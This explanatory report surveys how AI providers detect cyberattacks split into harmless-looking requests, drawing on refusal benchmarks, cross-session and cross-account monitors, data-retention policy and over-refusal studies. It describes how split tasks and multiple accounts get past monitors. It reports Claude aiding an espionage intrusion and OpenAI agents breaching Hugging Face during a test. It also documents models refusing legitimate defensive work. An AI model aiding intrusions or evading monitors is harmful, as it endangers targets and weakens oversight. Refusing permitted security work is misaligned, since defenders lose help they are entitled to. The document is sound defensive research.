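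Using the exploit on a stranger's computer would show that the code was meant for an attack, but that may happen weeks later and without the model. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) warns that organisations can't easily prevent exploit development, because it takes place outside their defences. MITRE's *Detection of Exploits* (2025) suggests that they look for the use of the exploit instead. If an AI model helps to write an exploit, its provider may therefore be the only outsider who could notice, though this is the stage where the provider has the least evidence.

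When a service runs only on its owner's computers, ownership matters from the start. Nobody can download a bank's website and everything behind it, so someone looking for its flaws usually has to send requests to the bank's computers.

### Refusals up to the exploit

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured refusals for each of three early steps of an attack. They gave ten models 430 vulnerable programs and asked them, in separate sessions, to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit.

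Five of the seven commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but they differed widely on the first step, finding and explaining a flaw. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 requests for that step, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half. Nearly all of the refusals came from the providers' filters, not from the models themselves.

These results support the first part of the order, although the five models started refusing at the proof of concept, which the library's maintainer needs. It would make sense to distinguish between proofs of concept by how far they would take an attacker. Three security experts rated each one this way, from a bare crash to a working attack. Starting with a proof of concept from the top level raised one open-weight model's successful exploits from 15 to 26 out of 27, and another's from 21 to 26.

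None of the commercial models used that distinction well. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the less dangerous proofs of concept and 13% of the more dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the less dangerous ones more often, at 93% compared with 76%. The distinction wasn't easy for the experts either, as two experts rating the same proof of concept agreed on which group it belonged in 82% of the time.

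A filter can also react too late. Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal. In 12 of the tasks that Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused, the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether seeing these early steps in sequence helps reveal an attack. On 50 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 44 requests when each step had its own session and 41 when all three shared one session. This fits the view that the early sequence reveals little, but it was a single small run, and the filter may have made poor use of the history.

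*PentestEval* (2025) reports the same order among older models, by a small margin. The models refused 6 of 648 requests to write or revise an exploit, and none of the requests to collect weaknesses, narrow them down or plan an attack.

Both studies used tasks that were openly about security, so neither measured how models treat ordinary debugging. They also didn't cover any stage after the exploit. The rest of the order of stages is based on providers' rules, MITRE's descriptions of real attacks and reasoning about what a provider can observe.

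### From live systems to stolen data

An exploit aimed at a stranger's server can be the same code as one tested on your own, with a different address. MITRE's entry on the 2025 espionage campaign lists developing an exploit separately from using it. Claude developed an exploit for a flaw in a target's system, and the group then used it to get in. Of the 26 techniques in the entry, about 21 involve scanning, entering or searching the victims' systems or taking their data.

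An AI provider can see contact with a target's systems if its model makes the connection or the user pastes in the results. If the user runs the code elsewhere, the provider sees only the code. Even a server's address may not reveal which company uses it, since many companies rent their servers and public records may name only the hosting company.

The use of stolen credentials is harder to place in this order. Programs routinely log in to databases with stored passwords, and a login with a stolen password looks the same. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) notes that attackers with real credentials may avoid malware to be harder to detect. It recommends looking for logins at unusual times, from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them, or by accounts that normally only software uses. That information is in the target's logs, which an AI provider can't see.

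The provider's best evidence of an attack is where a password came from. In the 2025 campaign, Claude extracted credentials from configuration files on compromised systems and tested them on other devices. That sequence would be hard to explain as software development, although each login could be explained that way on its own.

The content of the code matters most at the evasion stage, because few programmers need to hide their work from antivirus software or tamper with logs. In April 2026, MITRE split its defence evasion category into stealth and defence impairment, which roughly mean hiding from security tools and weakening them. Weakening a tool can be ordinary maintenance, as when an administrator switches off a scanner that is blocking an installation, so it matters more who owns the system. Evasion also reveals little about how dangerous an attacker is, since Guru and colleagues found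 it about as common among the lowest-risk accounts they studied as among the highest-risk ones.

Computers copy data routinely, and theft differs from a backup mainly in who owns the data and who controls the destination. The sequence of steps can also help tell them apart. In the 2025 campaign, Claude gathered the data into organised files before any of it left.

### A penetration test, an exercise and a bulk export

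An authorised penetration test may include every stage in the table, against systems that belong to somebody else. Most of the signs would point to an attack, and only the authorisation reliably distinguishes the test from one. OpenAI's rules forbid dual-use work by anyone who lacks permission or exceeds it, but a provider would need to see the tester's contract to know what the permission covers.

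Claiming to have permission is a poor substitute for disguising a request as programming. Saebo and colleagues tested five models with a few sentences of added context, such as a claim that the user was testing a client's systems. Three models responded much as they had without it. Opus 5.5 complied with fewer of the safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky ones, with its refusal rate falling from 54.5% to 20.8% under one of the four contexts.

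Anthropic therefore asks for evidence in advance. An in-house team that wants help with exploits must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Work for clients needs a separate approval. If the team's own staff do that work, the client receives only finished reports and never prompts the model. But Anthropic's published requirements don't include a list of the systems a team may test, so Anthropic still relies largely on the team to stay within its permission.

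A training exercise causes a different problem, because it can look like a real network under attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and none about analysing logs, though Anthropic now counts both kinds of work as benign.

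The models also refused more often when students mentioned that they were authorised, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% otherwise. Removing that mention from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. Those models are long out of date, so the rates probably don't apply to current ones. Requests like these are still hard to judge, because a single message about a compromised machine doesn't establish whether the machine belongs to a competition, an employer or a victim.

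The third case is an administrator who asks a model to copy a company's whole customer database to a new cloud service. The request resembles theft because it sends a large amount of data to an outside destination. Anthropic lists cloud administration as benign, but its definition of exfiltration includes transfers through well-known cloud providers, so the name of the service doesn't show whether the transfer is legitimate. That depends on who controls the receiving account, which the model's provider usually can't tell.

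The provider can't tell the administrator from an attacker by looking for an earlier break-in if the attacker stole the password with other tools and asks the model only to copy the database. An employee who takes the database to a competitor is even harder to detect, because both the password and the access to the data are genuine. So a single request from the last stage of an attack can be as ordinary as one from the first. The order in the table holds best when the same model handles several stages in a row and the provider judges them together.

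### Stages an attacker can do without the model

Screening has the most evidence late in an attack, provided the attacker is still using the model by then. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated attacks screened by a monitor that judged one conversation at a time. When a split attack took place entirely in one conversation, the monitor typically caught it as it gained access. Attacks spread over several accounts could get through most of the exploit before the monitor caught them.

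An attacker can do the late stages with other tools, such as open-weight models or the network scanners, password crackers and file-copying programs that existed long before language models. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused only 15 of 3,870 requests and completed about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Those tasks ended with the exploit, but a model that almost never refuses to write an exploit will probably also help copy files. The banned accounts in Anthropic's study seldom used Claude for lateral movement or exfiltration, perhaps because their owners had other tools or because Claude refused.

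Signs from the late stages therefore help a provider mainly against attackers who use its model for the whole operation, as the 2025 group largely did, and not against someone who gets an exploit from the model in pieces and uses it elsewhere. Organisations can detect some of these attacks by watching their own networks for unusual logins and large transfers, but they can't see an exploit being developed on someone else's computer. The provider whose model helped develop it may have records only of debugging.

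## Experiments on detecting split tasks across requests and accounts

A provider may be able to detect an attack split into ordinary debugging requests by comparing those requests with each other. Researchers have tested monitors that compare requests within one conversation, across one user's conversations and across many accounts. Monitors that kept a longer history of requests generally caught more split tasks. They did worst when the parts of an attack closely resembled other users' requests.

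### How researchers score a detector

A detector usually gives each request, conversation or user a suspicion score, and the provider sets the score that triggers an alarm. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that are flagged. Suppose 20 of a service's 1,000 users are attackers, and a monitor flags 25 users, of whom 15 are attackers. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Instead of precision, some studies report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items flagged. In this example it is 10/980, or about 1%.

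A lower threshold catches more attackers and flags more innocent people. AUC measures performance across all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common attackers are. Precision does depend on this, so a monitor with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if attackers are rare.

### One request compared with a user's history

Brown and colleagues, who split questions into parts and recovered many of the answers that GPT-5 had refused to give, also tested how easily a detector could spot the parts. The detector had to tell whether each part came from a question that leading models refuse or from one on a similar subject that they almost always answer. For comparison, they ran the same test with jailbreak prompts.

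Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, reached an AUC of 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on the jailbreaks. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the examples, which contained the same kinds of attacks as the test. Its AUC rose to 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. Even then, it detected the parts only slightly better than it had detected jailbreaks before the extra training.

Next, they tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful requests, assuming that the provider could trace all of a user's requests to one account. A simple monitor that examined only the latest requests worked well when about half of them were harmful. It failed when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of its limited memory. A better version works like this:

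1. The trained Llama Guard scores each of the user's requests separately.
2. The monitor keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, the monitor gives this list to a second model, with the most suspicious request first.
4. The second model looks for a pattern of misuse and labels the user harmful or harmless.
5. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's further requests.

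The simulated users made between 10 and 400 requests each. When the trained Llama Guard was also the second model, judging the list raised its AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse than the trained classifier at judging single requests but better at judging them together, perhaps because it could infer what they had in common.

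With an AUC of 0.86, a random attacker still scores below a random innocent user about one time in seven. Every classifier's false-alarm rate also rose significantly when harmless requests made up a large share of an attacker's history. This is probably because such a history looks much like an innocent user's, so the provider can catch the attacker only by lowering the threshold for everyone.

These scores may not carry over to programming, because all the parts came from exam-style questions and none involved debugging code. The harmless parts came from questions about hazardous subjects, which makes the test harder than sorting everyday traffic. But GPT-4.1 had rewritten the refused questions, so the detectors may have picked up differences in style as well as in harmfulness.

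### One conversation from start to finish

A provider can link requests most easily when they are all in one conversation. In 2025, Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a monitor for this case in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each new message, a model processes the conversation so far and rates how likely the requests are to serve a harmful goal together. The group also published DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking parts that people had checked. According to Pramod and colleagues, the group found that placing unrelated harmless tasks between the parts made the goal harder to recognise.

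Pramod and colleagues used this collection for a benchmark published in October 2026. They had Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 play an AI agent carrying out 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks with simulated tools. The full set has about 6,200 conversations, including some where harmless requests interrupt the harmful task and some where the agent refuses. Nearly half of the conversations involve a different attack, prompt injection, in which the agent finds malicious instructions in something it processes, such as an email.

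The benchmark also measures whether an alarm comes at a useful time. This window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the step that achieves the overall goal. In the earlier stolen-password example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending the deceptive email and mails out the passwords at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. The typical window in split tasks is only ten messages long.

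The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows results on split tasks for four of them, all using Gemma 4 as the monitor. The last two columns show results with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations, each at the threshold that gives the best result for that column.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any time (%) | First alarm inside the window (%) |
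|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78 | 33 |
| The purpose of all the requests so far | 0.96 | 96 | 17 |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94 | 43 |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93 | 50 |

Access to the whole conversation clearly improved detection. But the monitor that caught the most attacks had the worst timing, because it tended to raise the alarm before the agent had done anything harmful. Two sets of monitor instructions that the 2025 group wrote itself gave similar results, with AUCs of about 0.95 and timely alarms in 14% and 26% of attacks.

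An early alarm can be useful if the monitor has correctly predicted where a conversation is heading, since the provider may want to stop it sooner. Pramod and colleagues found that many early alarms were about preparatory steps, and that counting alarms up to four messages early as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. But an attacker's requests look most like an ordinary programmer's during preparation, so a monitor that flags preparatory steps will probably also interrupt people like the maintainer of the image library.

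With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also wrongly flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. But they generalised better to prompt injection, where the monitor that judged the agent's action reached an AUC of 0.99. The monitor that judged the purpose of the requests reached only 0.52, barely better than chance.

The timing figures are somewhat optimistic. When the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, the timely share fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of each window is also partly subjective. Claude Opus 5 chose it, and a second model that labeled 40 conversations picked the same message in only 67.5% of them.

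The more serious problem for exploit work is that many of these conversations contain an openly harmful act, which even a monitor with no memory can detect, while the five requests about the image library contain none.

### Separate conversations by the same user

When someone starts a new conversation for each part, the monitor has to find the related requests before it can judge them. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording, but the parts of one task may be worded very differently. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small search model to recognise requests that serve the same goal, then had a second model judge each request together with the related ones the first model found.

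They tested this on data from the 2025 work on sequential monitors, with the requests reworded. Given one related request, a judge based on Qwen3-8B had a recall of 52% and a precision of 92%. With five, recall rose to 74% and precision was 91%. The researchers also gave the judge five requests that they knew belonged to the same task, and recall was still only 77%. Better searching would therefore have added little here, because the judge often failed to recognise a harmful task even when given several of its parts.

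Liao and colleagues also hid the test requests among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Their search model's closest match belonged to the same task about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each test request, so similar requests reduced accuracy more than volume did. A coding assistant receives many similar requests, since thousands of people may ask about the same kind of crash in the same week.

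*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids searching by keeping an inventory for each user. Security experts first list the components each attack requires. After each session, a model checks which of these components the answers supplied and permanently adds them to the user's inventory. The monitor flags the user once the inventory covers a large enough share of any attack's list, regardless of the user's stated purpose.

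In a test with 336 scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions had a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 72.0%. The inventory reached a recall of 75.0%, with a precision of about 95%, so most of the gain came from having any memory across sessions. When the researchers deliberately cluttered the history, the inventory's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, while the 20-message monitor's recall fell from 59% to 43%.

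The inventory can detect only attacks that someone has listed, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two, phishing and making firebombs. A list for exploit development would be hard to write because maintainers need some of the same components as attackers. In one afternoon, the image library's maintainer collects an explanation of a crash, the faulty line and a file that triggers the crash, and all three belong on the list. Only later components, such as code that takes control of the program, would distinguish an attacker from the maintainer, and a filter on single requests already has a good chance of catching those.

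### Separate accounts

A provider can also compare requests without knowing which accounts belong together. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring*, by Brown and colleagues, scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from all users. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, or a single request is suspicious enough, a language model examines the group's most suspicious requests together. This happens rarely, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

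The researchers tested the new monitor on security challenges that AI agents had divided among several accounts. They hid these attacks among ordinary coding and web sessions and compared the monitor with one that evaluated each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0 | 2.7 |
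| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2 | 2.4–3.1 |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55 | 1.5 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 | 1.5 |

At a more sensitive setting with the larger background, the new monitor caught 85% of the attacks and flagged 4.3% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor flagged 9% of the harmless conversations when it caught as many attacks. The new monitor also caught attacks up to about 30% sooner, which matters because an early alarm may come before the attacker has a usable exploit.

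This is the most relevant of these studies, because the attacks were real security tasks carried out by agents. But the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and a commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Probably few of the background sessions involved someone tracing a memory error to fix it, so the test is also weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag such people.

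Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that it could scatter one attack among several groups, and that it kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts. The researchers concluded that a determined attacker could still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

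Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the provider has no account information. TwinGate uses two language models to compare each request with all earlier ones. One was trained to group the parts of harmful tasks, and the other checks that the requests don't merely share a topic. On the researchers' own dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

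TwinGate did much worse in a stricter test by Sun and colleagues, in the later paper on unlinkable accounts. When false alarms were kept acceptably low, neither TwinGate nor a monitor modelled on the grouping method of Brown and colleagues stopped any of the attacks. None of the methods the researchers tried could reliably stop attacks while keeping false alarms that low, unless they had further evidence of which requests belonged together.

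The difference probably comes from the harmless requests. In TwinGate's own dataset, the harmful parts came from harmful aims and the harmless parts from harmless ones, so a request's subject often hinted at its aim. In the stricter test, legitimate users asked for the same pieces of code as the attacker. Exploit development probably falls between the two, because only its early steps look like ordinary debugging.

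### Checks on stored traffic

Providers also search their records after the fact, which is often called offline monitoring. They can use slower, more expensive models and have people investigate the results, but by then they can stop only what remains of an attack. Anthropic's tool Clio groups millions of conversation excerpts to reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic has published no figures for how well it detects misuse.

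The usual response is to ban the account. Anthropic banned accounts throughout its investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign, and Brown and colleagues cite this as evidence that action against accounts can work even when individual requests look harmless. But the bans did not prevent the handful of successful intrusions that Anthropic confirmed.

These checks require records of earlier requests, but many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which a provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. That protects confidential material, but nobody can then compare today's requests with last week's.

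The 30-day storage rule that came with Fable 5 restricted these agreements. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule took effect on June 9, 2026, "for trust and safety purposes", and covered every platform that offered the models, including other companies' clouds. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored their traffic.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that they couldn't opt out of the rule and that it overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers complained the rule made Anthropic's most capable models difficult to use with sensitive information.

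On September 1, Anthropic announced its compromise, a planned system for monitoring records in the customer's own cloud. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the company developed the system with more than 100 customers in industries such as banking, healthcare and law, and eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

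Anthropic still requires 30-day data retention for models such as Fable 5.1 unless it has authorised an exception, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November, business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

The compromise probably preserves most of what a monitor needs to follow one customer over time. It may make it harder to compare customers with each other, which is how monitors that work across accounts find their evidence. Large, known companies are less likely than anonymous users to plan attacks, but exempting them still carries risk because attackers can steal a company's access.

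### Stolen access keys

An access key is a code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the provider. Anthropic reported in September that some of the misuse it had seen over the previous few months involved stolen business credentials, and that such cases were hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The French-speaking hacktivist in its threat report relied on stolen keys for much of a campaign.

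Monitoring by account assumes that the requests on one account serve one user's purposes. With a stolen key, the attacker's requests are mixed with the owner's, and a large company may have hundreds of programmers sharing an account. The 30 most suspicious requests on such an account could easily be the company's own security work. A sudden change in activity may reveal the theft, but starting a new project also changes a company's activity.

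A stolen key also makes it harder for the provider to respond. Banning the account cuts off its owner, who may depend on the model for daily work. The provider would do better to warn the owner and replace the key, but it first has to work out that someone else sent the requests.

### Gaps between accounts and providers

An attacker who uses several accounts is harder to follow but also faces obstacles. Brown and colleagues note that each new account may need its own payment details or identity check, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers make disposable accounts harder to get. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts through details that are harder to change, such as payment methods and devices. This would help a monitor follow activity across accounts, but it could also link accounts that belong to different people, such as colleagues who share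 a company card.

None of this helps if the attacker does part of the work through another company. Each provider then has only some of the requests, and if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no provider has any record of the work done on it. AI companies already exchange some technical traces of attacks, as Anthropic did after the 2025 campaign. Pooling customers' prompts would be a much bigger step, and many of the businesses that objected to one company storing their data for 30 days would presumably object to it.

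### Privacy

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs would have to store and search sensitive conversations, which raises questions of consent, access and auditing. They also warn that it could mistake unrelated requests for a harmful plan and block an innocent person. They therefore propose it as a way to choose cases for closer examination, not as a complete defence. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as both an ethical and a technical problem.

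The conflict with privacy is hard to avoid, because these monitors improve on single-request filters by keeping longer records and linking more accounts. Storing the records in the customer's own cloud changes who holds them, but the provider's software still searches them. A programmer whose work happens to resemble an attack may have to explain weeks of requests to an investigator, whereas a single-request filter would have blocked only one.

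## What stricter screening costs programmers and defenders

A provider that doesn't want to store and compare weeks of its customers' requests can instead screen each request more strictly. This will stop more pieces of split attacks, but also more ordinary work. Researchers call the blocking of legitimate requests over-refusal, and among programmers it mainly affects people who trace crashes, repair vulnerabilities or investigate break-ins.

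### How the safety margin works

A classifier in effect scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets that score low to create a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier has scored too low. It also absorbs minor jailbreaks, which get only slightly past the classifier.

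This works as long as harmful requests generally score higher than harmless ones, which is reasonable to assume when someone asks for a finished exploit. But the parts of a split attack can score the same as a maintainer's requests. To block an attacker's question about why the image library crashes, the provider would have to widen the margin until it covered the maintainer's question and those of everyone else debugging a similar crash. Anthropic attributes most blocks on debugging to the margin.

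How wide the margin should be depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to block honest work. Let p be the chance that a request is hostile, H the harm if the model answers a hostile request, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. On average, blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If H is 1,000 times C, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. About 999 in 1,000 requests at that threshold would be legitimate. So a filter can be a sensible choice even if most of the requests it blocks are legitimate, as long as it prevents enough harm.

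### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose programmers send a coding model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter correctly allows 99% of legitimate requests, but attackers are so rare that fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are hostile. It blocks about 111 legitimate requests for each hostile one it catches, so by the rule above it is worth having only if answering a hostile request does more than 111 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

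Now suppose the provider makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99 hostile requests instead of 90 but wrongly flags 3% of legitimate requests instead of 1%. Catching those nine extra requests adds 19,998 false alarms, or 2,222 for each one caught. The hardest hostile requests to catch are those that look most like ordinary work, and these likely include the parts of a split task.

False alarms also add up for the individual programmer. Someone who sends 50 requests in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the alarms are independent. In practice they probably aren't, because a person who works on memory errors may get several a day while a colleague who designs web pages gets none.

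Developers test for false alarms before they release a filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google evaluates probes that detect cyber misuse. The tests include real attacks and anonymized, harmless user traffic that a probe should not flag. The harmless prompts in the validation stage were all unrelated to coding, while those in the final test were all coding prompts. The final test therefore shows whether a probe that doesn't flag ordinary chat also doesn't flag ordinary programming. But a random sample of coding traffic probably contains few people tracing a memory error, so a probe could have a very low false-alarm rate on the whole sample and still flag many of them.

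### How often Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious, and that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block benign requests. According to Forrester, the company said Fable 5 passed something to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions.

That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and it covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. It is also a share of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean that only about one request in 390 triggered a block.

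A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took the 5% for a false-positive rate and objected that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing, and that even the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities frequently did so. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, similarly told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically passed on routine work in incident response, detection and basic forensics.

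These reports don't contradict Anthropic's figure. If 2% of all sessions were about security and Fable 5 had passed on every one, the total could still have been below 5%. Someone who does only security work would have run into the filter constantly, while most other users would never have noticed it.

Outside testers' counts vary in the same way. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected several of them shortly after the launch.

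| Test | Kind of task | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8%, mostly science questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| ProgramBench | Programming | 100% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Specialist knowledge | Nearly 100% |

Each test's designers decided how much biology or security to include, so these percentages describe the tests rather than real users' traffic. They do show how an average can hide a large drop in one subject. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

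By contrast, Endor Labs, a company that sells tools for securing code, gave 200 security-relevant coding tasks to the newly released Fable 5 and recorded no safety refusals. So at least some secure coding got through the original classifier. But Anthropic retrained the classifier after this test, and the new version was stricter about this kind of work.

### What changed after the launch

Anthropic retrained the classifier in June 2026, after Amazon's test, and the new version raised false alarms more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reported how often the new version blocked Amazon's technique, but not how much false alarms increased.

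The filters then became less intrusive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. For medical and biology questions, the reduction was 85%. The report called the interventions a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. (Perla's company presumably benefits when customers use several models.)

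Anthropic later recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1. If the two reductions measured the same thing for the same users, 16% of the original blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). Most users probably saw a smaller combined reduction, since the September figure applied only to some users.

Some of the improvement also came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so a request that was correctly blocked in August might not be blocked in September. That helps users just as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at distinguishing attackers from maintainers.

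Anthropic tested accuracy more directly in its September report on Fable 5.1. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic had chosen a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cyber tasks than those two models. The sample may understate the problem, because it wouldn't include people who had already moved their security work to another company's model.

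In the same report, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every example in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, so Anthropic reduced false alarms without missing anything on that test. But the examples came from the prohibited and high-risk categories, so the test couldn't show whether the new classifier let through more of the harmless-looking parts of a split attack.

### Tests of over-refusal on security tasks

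Campbell and colleagues studied students' requests from a US college defence competition and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures count answers that were too vague to be useful as refusals. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an intrusion.

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Students who used those words may also have been asking for riskier things, so the words may not explain the whole gap. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals. A predictor given only the presence of such words and any claim of authorisation did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of each request's meaning reached 0.83. The models therefore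 seem to have reacted to how close a request came to harmful subjects in general, which defenders can't avoid.

These rates come from 2024 models, but the paper's warning about AI agents has become more relevant since then. A person who gets a refusal can do the job by hand, but an AI agent defending a network might leave a machine exposed and report that it had finished.

*MobileCybench* (2026) is one of two newer benchmarks that measured blocks on agents as a by-product. Five agents tried to reproduce flaws in mobile apps, the same sort of task as the image library maintainer's request for a file that triggers the crash. Two of the agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's filter interrupted them 86 times across 66 runs. The study had 471 transcripts from all five agents, so the filter affected at least 14% of the recorded runs by these two. Some runs continued after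 a block.

The researchers also had a small version of the filter's problem when they first looked for blocks in the transcripts. Their search for words like "refused" kept matching ordinary debugging messages such as "connection refused".

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested whether coding agents can do their work under a strict security policy. The provider's safeguards were triggered in 98 trials, all on 16 of the 89 tasks, and four tasks accounted for nearly half of those trials. Three of the four involved security or code-breaking, and the other was about proteins. The safeguards ended the attempt in 73 trials. Some of those attempts couldn't have succeeded under the policy anyway, but 51 of the failures were on tasks known to be solvable, so the safeguards may have prevented up to 51 successes.

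Rerouting didn't always help. In the protein task, Opus 4.8 handled every request in Fable 5's place but still refused, as did every other Claude model in the study.

None of these studies estimated how often a filter stops someone fixing an ordinary bug. The competition and *MobileCybench* were about security, and in *Permission Denied* the blocks fell on a few unusual tasks. Together, they are good evidence that most blocks fall on security work. The main evidence about everyday debugging is still Anthropic's statement from June, which gave no figures.

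### What security professionals report

The best-documented complaint dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that got out of control. Hugging Face's staff used AI to help examine 17,600 intrusion logs. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to analyse the attackers' commands and exploits. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers.

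Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart as benign, so this looks like over-refusal even by the company's own rules. The harm from the wrong block, C in the formula above, was also much greater than the loss of a minute of a programmer's time.

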